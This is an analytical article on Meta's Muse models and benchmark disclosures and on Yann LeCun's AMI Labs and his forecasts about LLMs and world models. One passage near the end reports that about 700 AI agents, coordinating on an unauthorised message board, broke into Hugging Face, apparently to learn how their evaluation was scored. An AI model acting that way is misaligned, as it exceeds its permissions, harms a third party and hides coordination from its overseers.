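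Wang and Zuckerberg appeared together in October on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Witman (2026) recounts in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that they traced their partnership to a phone call in April 2025, soon after Llama 4 came out. Two days later, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo in which he recommended building a small team of exceptional people and being willing to start over.

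On the podcast, Zuckerberg said that Meta had been "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4". He had been prepared to rebuild the team. This is the closest he has come to confirming LeCun's account of the reorganisation. It also supports the view that the model's weakness mattered more than its Arena score, since "trajectory" refers to where the next models were heading.

According to Witman, the stakes for Wang were enormous. Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside several times at the end of 2025 to warn that the model had to be good because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

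That money makes it hard to credit or blame Wang for the results. He had broad freedom to make decisions, far more computing power than the Llama team, and dozens of expensive recruits who had already built reasoning models elsewhere. Another manager might have done as well with the same resources. Still, many well-funded projects fail, including Behemoth, and Wang's team produced a competitive model in nine months.

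The Muse agent, an app that carries out personal tasks for its user, has been the most visible success with the public. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September. Witman cites figures from the research company Sensor Tower showing that it became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

Downloads are weak evidence of how good the agent is, because they show curiosity and because Meta can advertise to billions of users. They are not evidence about Wonder, which came out five weeks later. At its release, Meta said only that Wonder would "soon" power parts of the app, beginning with paying subscribers.

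### Who arrived and who left

Meta could still attract well-known researchers. On 29 June, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reported that Dawn Song, a computer scientist known for her work on security, had become vice-president of AI research. On 24 August, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that a source familiar with the matter had confirmed Metz's move to MSL.

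These appointments are weak evidence against LeCun's suggestion that Wang would not understand what attracts a researcher, since money also attracts researchers, whoever runs the laboratory. Metz had also been changing jobs often. He had returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026 after working at the start-up Thinking Machines, so Meta was his second new employer in eight months.

LeCun's prediction of departures was most likely about the people who had built Llama, so neither hire shows whether he was right. Checking the prediction would require knowing how many of them were still at Meta in January and how many left afterwards. The staff figures from the October 2025 job cuts don't help because they are older than the prediction.

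Arrivals are also easier to track than departures, because companies tend to publicize famous recruits, while most engineers leave without any announcement. Two prominent hires are therefore not evidence that few people left. LeCun's prediction is unproven, but it is plausible because he and Zuckerberg both describe a team that Meta meant to replace.

With the Muse models, Wang has shown that he can run an organisation that builds good LLMs, but this addresses only part of LeCun's criticism of his research leadership. LeCun had doubted that Wang understood how people practise research. That understanding matters most in a laboratory like FAIR, where the work may not lead to a product for years. A high place on the Intelligence Index doesn't show whether such work is flourishing at Meta.

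### What Meta now discloses about its tests

When Muse Spark came out, Gizmodo advised readers to be wary of its scores because people had accused Meta of fudging benchmarks before and Meta had published no paper with the model. The caution was reasonable, though Meta published notes on how it had tested the model and later a long safety report.

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes the settings for each test. Meta ran every model at its highest reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model may work on a problem. For most rivals' scores, it used the higher of the developer's own figure and Meta's measurement. It averaged results over 15 attempts per problem on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and over four on GPQA Diamond. It left out one of xAI's results because it suspected its own method was unfair to that model.

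Meta listed the test questions it had repaired, which lets readers work out how much the repairs could have affected its score. It fixed five on SWE-Bench Verified, three of which were so faulty that the official correct answers failed. Google had already repaired the same three. The other two repairs could have raised Meta's score by at most 0.4 percentage points, because the benchmark has 500 problems.

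The July report on version 1.1 is better still. Meta states in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it obtained all the model's general capability results through the paid API at one named reasoning setting. Customers could therefore use the model that earned the scores, which addresses the main fault in the Llama 4 launch. Some figures came from outside organisations, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

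The safety tests used up to three configurations, and Meta named each one:

- the released model without the surrounding safeguards
- the complete product with its safeguards
- a "helpful-only" variant that had not learned to refuse requests

Nobody outside Meta could use the helpful-only variant, but Meta labelled it clearly and used it to estimate the most the model could do in dangerous areas. Testing an unreleased variant is fine if readers know what it is.

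Meta also published unflattering results. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, Spark 1.1 scored 59.0, compared with 81.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. In a safety report, though, a low score is partly good news because it suggests the model is less capable of hacking.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) pointed out that the version of Spark 1.3 that scored 62 and came third on the index was in limited preview for Meta's partners. Most developers could not try it. This resembles the Llama 4 problem, though Artificial Analysis stated the restriction in the same sentence as the score, and an outside company ran the tests.

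Wonder raises a similar difficulty because one name covers two models. Park (2026), in *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, an article on a Korean forum for AI developers, went through the 14 results in Meta's launch table. A Wonder model came first in seven, but the standard Wonder, the only one in the API, beat all three rival models in only four. A developer who sees seven first places and then buys API access will get a weaker model than expected.

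Wonder Full earned most of the first places, and Park warns that developers can't reproduce its scores through the API. Setting the standard Wonder to maximum effort does not turn it into Wonder Full. But Meta scored the two models separately and stated where each was available, and anyone can use the better one for $50. That is an improvement on April 2025, when the public couldn't buy access to Experimental Maverick.

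Several of Meta's own figures still lack a good independent check. Tenten, a site for developers, examined the Spark 1.3 results and found that Meta had run important coding tests itself and that the public leaderboards had no matching entry. Tenten called this a reproducibility problem and did not accuse Meta of cheating.

| Test | Model | Meta's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1, long programming tasks | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4 | No leaderboard entry when Tenten checked |
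| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks on a command line | Muse Spark 1.3 | 88.8 | No accepted entry when Tenten checked |
| SWE-Marathon, very long software projects | Muse Wonder series | 57.5 | 53.1, for Wonder Full |
| MemoryBench | Muse Wonder | 85.6 | None; the test is internal to Meta |

Wonder Full also ranked first on the official SWE-Marathon leaderboard, but with a smaller lead than Meta reported, only 1.8 points over Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different settings could easily explain a gap of 4.4 points between two runs of an agent test, so this is not a sign of dishonesty, but it is a reason to trust Meta's small leads less than its large ones.

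Meta itself raised the accusation of "benchmaxxing", which means training a model to do well on popular tests without making it more capable in general. For Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) plots the average score on the kinds of task Meta had concentrated on late in training against the average on tasks it had not targeted. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for Spark predicted.

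This is a sensible way to study the problem, and it is refreshing that a company admits it trains for some tests more than others. But Meta chose which tasks went into each group, and the chart includes only Meta's models. The chart supports the claim that Wonder generalises better than Spark did, though it can't show that the problem affects Meta's models less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The April notes do not include the number of candidate versions of Muse Spark that Meta tested before choosing one. Few companies publish this number, but without it, readers cannot judge how much selection contributed to the model's benchmark results.

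### MemoryBench and Humanity's Last Exam

Meta's clearest lead on memory is on MemoryBench, a test it wrote to measure whether an agent remembers useful facts about its user across conversations. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, lists the scores as 85.6 for Wonder, 81.5 for Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra. It also notes that Meta's documentation doesn't give the number of questions in the test.

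That number matters. Suppose that each question is simply right or wrong and that the two models' mistakes are independent. The standard error of the difference between 85.6% and 81.5% on a test with n questions is then

√[(0.856 × 0.144 + 0.815 × 0.185) / n]

With 100 questions, the standard error of the lead is about 5.2 percentage points, which is more than the 4.1-point lead itself. The test would need about 650 questions for the lead to be twice its standard error. A smaller test could be enough if the models tend to fail on the same questions, but nobody outside Meta can do the calculation properly.

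Meta can fairly reply that a company adding a new ability often has to write its own test, because no established one exists. Rivals can't have trained on questions they have never seen, and Meta's models can't pick them up by accident from the web. MemoryBench was also only one of 14 rows in Meta's table, which showed Opus 5.5 ahead of Meta on several others, including the Intelligence Index.

But keeping a test internal guards against accidental leaks more than against tuning by the company that wrote it. Meta's engineers knew what MemoryBench measured and could adjust the model until it did well. Wonder Full, the stronger model overall, scored 85.5, practically the same as the standard Wonder, so the lead probably comes from something Meta did to both models for this kind of task. That change may have improved memory in a useful way, or it may have fitted the models closely to Meta's idea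 of memory. An outside group would need the test questions to find out which.

The Stochastic Parrot ran a small memory test of its own, but its privacy settings prevented it from connecting to Wonder. The four other models it tested each answered all 24 questions correctly. The failed connection is not evidence that Meta manipulated anything, and neither is a public demonstration that goes wrong. A single failure can come from a bad connection or an unlucky attempt, and it doesn't reveal how Meta calculated a published average.

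A different complaint concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that Meta used to test Muse Spark. Scale AI created it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, while Wang was still Scale's chief executive, so he might seem to have a conflict of interest.

The connection gives Meta little obvious advantage. Meta used the complete public set of 2,500 questions, which any competitor could also study or train on. It followed the official marking procedure, with an OpenAI model as the judge. When its own model could search the web, Meta blocked several sites where the answers might appear. There would be more reason for suspicion if Meta appeared to have had special access to unpublished material, or if its score fell sharply when someone else ran the test.

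Meta's current tie to Scale AI, through its large non-voting stake, is more awkward. Meta's July report takes its scores on two other tests, MCP Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale, which runs the public leaderboards for both. An outside measurement by a partly owned company is still better than a purely internal one, but Meta shouldn't count it as fully independent. The report would be stronger if it mentioned the stake beside the scores.

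### The software around the model

Unlike scores on multiple-choice tests, scores on agent tests depend partly on the harness, the program that gives a model tools, returns the results of its actions and decides when to stop. A good harness can help the same model finish more tasks, so if two companies use different ones, the gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in harnesses.

This affects many of Meta's comparisons. For coding and agent tests in the July report, Meta generally used scores that its rivals had published, which came from their own set-ups. On SWE-Bench Pro, Scale tested Spark 1.1 with a simple public harness called mini-swe-agent, while the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from their developers. Tenten makes the same objection to a Spark 1.3 result on questions about large codebases, because that result can't show how the model would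 compare with a rival inside the rival's own coding tool.

The objection is correct, but the bias doesn't always favour Meta. Developers usually report scores from a harness that suits their model, so the arrangement probably helped Meta's competitors on SWE-Bench Pro. Running every model in one harness wouldn't be neutral either. When Meta did this for tests where rivals had published no scores, it warned that its tools and instructions might not suit other companies' models, which might do better in a different harness. Those comparisons probably favoured Meta.

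Muse Ember's scores show how much this can matter. In Artificial Analysis' own coding tests, it beat Claude Haiku 5.5 on one, by 40.9% to 32.8%, and lost on another, by 27.2% to 34.9%. On a separate coding index, with each model running in its maker's coding agent, Ember scored 46 and Haiku 37. The tests differed, so the harness may not explain the whole change. The 46 is a reasonable guide for someone who plans to use Muse Code, but the mixed results are more relevant to a developer building Ember into other software.

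## LeCun's company and his forecasts in 2026

LeCun founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to LLMs. In 2026, the company had a great deal of money and several well-known researchers but no product. Over the same months, LLMs improved enormously at mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, where he had expected them to struggle. His claim that LLMs cannot lead to superintelligence is still unresolved, but the best evidence for it now comes from vision and physical work.

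### A billion dollars for research

On 10 March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), investors valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money. Adding the new money gives about $4.5 billion, the figure in Sacra's *AMI Labs*, so the investors got a little under a quarter of the company. The valuation matched the one Fortune had reported in December, when LeCun was seeking only about €500 million.

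Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office led the round. Other investors included Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, the French industrial group Marcel Dassault and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Meta does not appear on Sacra's long list of backers.

Several of these companies make cars, chips or aircraft, which suits LeCun's plan to sell to industry. But they were relying on his reputation, because they had no finished technology to judge. Hawley (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines* that AMI had no product, no revenue and, by its own admission, no prospect of either soon.

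The founding team came largely from Meta's AI research organisation, according to Futurum's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*. Alexandre LeBrun became chief executive, Saining Xie chief science officer, and Pascale Fung chief research and innovation officer. Michael Rabbat, who had worked with LeCun on an earlier JEPA for images, became vice-president of world models. The team's makeup somewhat supports LeCun's view that Meta had become less attractive to researchers like him, though his old colleagues might have followed him anyway.

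AMI has said very little about what it will sell. At a conference in September, Rabbat described the company as in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. World Labs, a rival founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had shown outsiders more, including Marble, a platform that generates explorable game environments, but its demonstrations were not yet a focused product either.

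### The forecast of "baby" versions

At the start of 2026, LeCun forecast that "baby" versions of his systems would appear within a year. That year is nearly over, and whether he was right depends on what counts as a "baby" version.

In March, LeCun and four colleagues described LeWorldModel, a small world model. It has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor and compresses each video frame into 192 numbers. Cuth (2026), in *Inside LeWorldModel*, reports that it plans 48 times faster than its closest rival among larger models. Its training loss needs only two terms, while earlier JEPAs needed up to seven. Glitchwire lists the institutions behind it as Mila, New York University, Samsung's AI laboratory and Brown University, but not AMI.

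If LeWorldModel counts, the forecast came true within three months. But by that standard LeCun was forecasting something that already existed, since V-JEPA 2 had planned the movements of real robot arms in June 2025. A more interesting forecast would be that AMI itself would let outsiders try an early system, but AMI has not announced one. The live demonstration that accompanied LeCun's October study writes captions for photographs, which is not what he means by a world model.

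So the forecast looks wrong from a customer's point of view, although a partner may be testing something in private. LeCun had also said that the first year would go to research, so the lack of a product does not break a promise. AMI also has much less money than the LLM companies. Its whole funding round was less than 1% of what Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA, LeCun's simplified training method, can recover the hidden variables of a broad class of artificial worlds. In a video of a moving ball, for example, the hidden variables might be the ball's position and speed, and the result means that a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation would give the position. The proof assumes that the rules of change stay the same over time and that random noise is added at each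 step, which may not be true of real kitchens and factories. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory but showed that current models were still brittle.

### A small model against one 660 times its size

The result that attracted the most attention came out on 29 October. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, summarised it as a claim that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger, and quoted an enthusiast on X who wrote that LeCun was right. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, measured something narrower. They tested how closely a text model and a separate image model match in which things they represent as similar.

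The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which MIT researchers proposed in 2024, holds that AI models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable, even if one learns from text and another from pictures. To measure the similarity, Balestriero and LeCun used an existing test with 1,024 captioned images:

1. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, turns every image into a list of numbers, and the researchers find the ten other images closest to each one.
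2. The text model does the same with the captions, which gives the ten closest captions to each one.
3. The researchers count how many of the ten neighbours match, divide by ten and average over all the pairs.

score = average of (matching neighbours / 10)

Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The table also shows agreement with an image model from CLIP, an OpenAI system trained on images and their captions.

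| Text model | Parameters | Agreement with DINOv2 | Agreement with CLIP's image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 0.184 | 0.230 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| Next-token model trained on the same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 | 0.146 |
| JEPA trained on altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 | 0.116 |

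A score of 0.184 means that about 1.8 of the small model's ten neighbours matched DINOv2's, compared with about 1.5 for the much larger Qwen model. The small model led by only a third of a neighbour, and for both text models more than eight of the ten neighbours did not match.

The training method explains why a small model could do so well. Balestriero and LeCun used text describing 940 million web images. Their JEPA takes two different descriptions of an image and learns to give them similar representations. Because the descriptions share a scene but not their wording, training favors representations that record the scene and ignore the wording. An LLM instead learns to continue a document from its beginning. The two parts share an author and a style, so the LLM has to use part of its capacity for these.

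The fairest test of this idea compares the two small models trained on the same texts, because they differ mainly in training method. The JEPA scored 0.184 and the next-token model 0.111. An earlier JEPA run reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while the next-token model needed 900 million, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. The JEPA still had an advantage in this test, because the researchers tuned the training settings only for it.

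The comparison with Qwen is much less even. Two of the three texts for each image were descriptions that LLaVA, another AI system, generated from the image. The JEPA received no images, but it was trained on hundreds of millions of these descriptions. In a smaller experiment, replacing them with paraphrases of the original web text cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun say that their comparisons with large LLMs rely on LLaVA's descriptions. The result was also sensitive to the training settings. A fourth run of the JEPA, with one setting changed, scored only 0.121, below Qwen, though the average of all four runs was still 0.168.

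The study also contains a theorem that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same situations in the world. The proof assumes that every observation fully determines the situation behind it, which a caption such as "a dog on a beach" doesn't do. The researchers acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

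More importantly for LeCun's larger argument, the theorem doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the ones he wants to use as world models. The small model produces representations but cannot plan, answer a question or write a sentence. The study tests whether those representations resemble DINOv2's, not whether they are accurate. The underlying hypothesis is also disputed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato’s Cave*, call the experimental evidence for it fragile, and EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes further work that complicates the question.

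### The November sequel and its use of LLMs

A month later, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) addressed the objection about LLaVA in *Platonic Reasoning*. They had an LLM trained without images write two descriptions of an imagined photograph for each of 10 million Wikipedia sentences. A 109-million-parameter JEPA trained on these descriptions scored 0.188 against a larger version of DINOv2. The best of 30 language models, which had up to 284 billion parameters, scored 0.169.

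The best language model was again Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024. Much newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4, scored lower, although they are far better at answering questions and writing programs. A measure on which LLMs get worse as they become more capable can't be a good guide to their intelligence. It may still capture something useful about how efficiently a model learns what the world looks like.

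In the more practical second half of the paper, the researchers wanted an LLM to answer questions about data it cannot read, such as physical simulations. They used an existing encoder for the simulations, trained a JEPA on written descriptions of such systems, and fitted a simple mathematical map between the two from only ten examples. For each new simulation, the system found the five closest descriptions and passed them to an ordinary LLM, which answered the question.

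This scored 66.2 on open questions about the simulations, compared with 51.3 for image-reading LLMs fine-tuned on the same ten examples. When the researchers swapped the five descriptions for random ones, the score fell to 36.4, so the LLM was using information about the simulation. But they had used a few hundred further examples to choose the settings, and the models used for comparison were open ones with around 30 billion parameters, not the strongest available. On photographs and sounds, LLMs that can already take them in directly did better.

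An LLM generated the photographs for the first experiment, and an LLM answered the questions in the second. LeCun's newest research therefore uses JEPA to give LLMs something they lack, not to replace them.

### What LeCun now says about LLMs

This is consistent with his public position, which people often exaggerate. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, LeCun said that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code. His remark that they are "completely useless, essentially" was about "real signals" such as video and readings from industrial sensors, according to the full quotation in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

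LeCun has helped to improve LLMs. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adapts LeCun's training method to language models, and *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by the same three researchers, proposes a way to train LLMs on less data. This work suggests that he sees value in LLMs, though he denies that they can be enough on their own.

In June he also told CNBC that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). This business forecast could be right even if he is wrong about the science, because a company can go bankrupt selling a technology that works.

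In an October interview with Fortune, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents involving rogue AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

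He had a point about the sandboxes, but the incident fits badly with his January claim that LLMs cannot plan. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how their evaluation was scored. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and it is hard to see how they could have done it without some planning.

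His most careful statement of the year is in the October study, where he and Balestriero call next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to the kind of representation they measured. This is a weaker claim than "dead end", because an inefficient method can still succeed with enough spending, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

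In November 2026, systems built on language models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics. LeCun had argued in 2024 that LLMs were weak at mathematics and that their errors multiply in long answers. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years must have required a very long chain of reasoning, so these systems either make very few fatal errors or find and repair them.

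LeCun could repeat his remark to James Manyika that systems with search added are no longer pure LLMs, but that would exempt nearly everything the leading companies build from his claims about LLMs. His better reply is that a computer can check a proof but can't check a robot's housework. That distinction is reasonable, but it concedes a great deal, because if LLMs can beat every human mathematician at a problem like this, they are already superhuman in one of the most demanding kinds of thought.

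ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what LeCun means by intelligence. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the test came out in March, people could solve all of the games and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

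The 30-point gap between the set-ups means that the software around the model contributed to the higher score, so 70.3% is the safer figure to compare with other models. Even that is a huge improvement in eight months. To do well, a player has to predict what a move will do in an unfamiliar situation and choose moves accordingly, which is close to LeCun's description of planning with a world model. The games are far simpler than a kitchen, with clean graphics and a small choice of moves, but the results suggest that LLMs can cope with some entirely new situations, which LeCun had doubted.

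### Pictures and household robots

LLMs are weaker at visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had previously got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. LeCun would expect this, because a model trained mostly on language can reason for longer about a picture without perceiving it any better.

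The 73% is a share of the errors, though, and the best models made few errors. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model that scored 97% would miss about 16 of the 544 questions, and if 73% of those misses were visual, it would have made only about 12 visual errors. The top models' average fell to 86% when Kelly et al. required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly changed questions. A robot that misjudged one object in seven would often damage things. Still, this looks more like a weakness that companies are gradually reducing than a fundamental limit.

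Other researchers also doubt that LLMs understand physical space. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese feature on world models, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys and had no usable map. This result can't establish a limit for the systems of late 2026, because the model was trained two years earlier for one narrow purpose.

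In the same article, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, said that nobody designed LLMs for everyday tasks like folding clothes, which is why people are interested in alternatives. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, agreed that LLMs make many mistakes about space and physical situations. But she complained that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model must represent or whether having one would produce general intelligence. Her objection applies to AMI, which has raised a billion dollars to build a world model.

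LeCun's favourite evidence is the absence of household robots. In July he said that we lack them, along with cars that can drive themselves anywhere, because LLMs are weak with real-world signals. He obviously meant general-purpose robots, since plenty of homes have a robot vacuum cleaner. The gap is real, because no machine on sale can be trusted to clear an unfamiliar dinner table as a ten-year-old can.

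It is less clear that LLMs are to blame for the lack of a household robot. Such a robot also needs hands that are dexterous, durable and cheap, and it must not hurt anyone. Engineers have spent decades trying many methods other than LLMs, including LeCun's, and none has produced one, which shows that the problem is hard for everybody.

### What would count against him

LeCun's claim is hard to refute partly because there is no clear boundary between LLMs and world models. An LLM can be described as a limited world model in which the situation is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. Developers can extend it step by step, by having it predict several tokens at once or an abstract summary of what comes next, until it looks rather like a JEPA. If an LLM company succeeded that way, both sides could claim to have been right.

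A fair test would therefore have to fix the definition in advance. A sensible definition would count any system whose main component learned mostly by predicting tokens, even if its developers later trained it by trial and error and gave it tools. The test could use LeCun's own examples. His claim would be in serious doubt if such a system could learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, or control a robot that clears tables as reliably as a ten-year-old in homes it had never visited. The system would have to do this without a separately trained model that predicts the physical effects of its actions, because otherwise he could fairly credit that model with the success.

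More proofs by LLMs, however brilliant, would not refute LeCun's case, since he now accepts that LLMs are good with symbols. A high score on questions about pictures would weaken his case but not refute it, because recognising a cup is much easier than picking it up. AMI's failure would prove little either way, because LLMs might still need a good world model even if one company could not build it.

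The strongest evidence for LeCun's view would be a JEPA-based robot that does ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes while LLM-based robots of similar cost keep failing. V-JEPA 2 showed a modest advantage of this kind in its 2025 robot tests, and AMI now has the money to try the approach on a larger scale.
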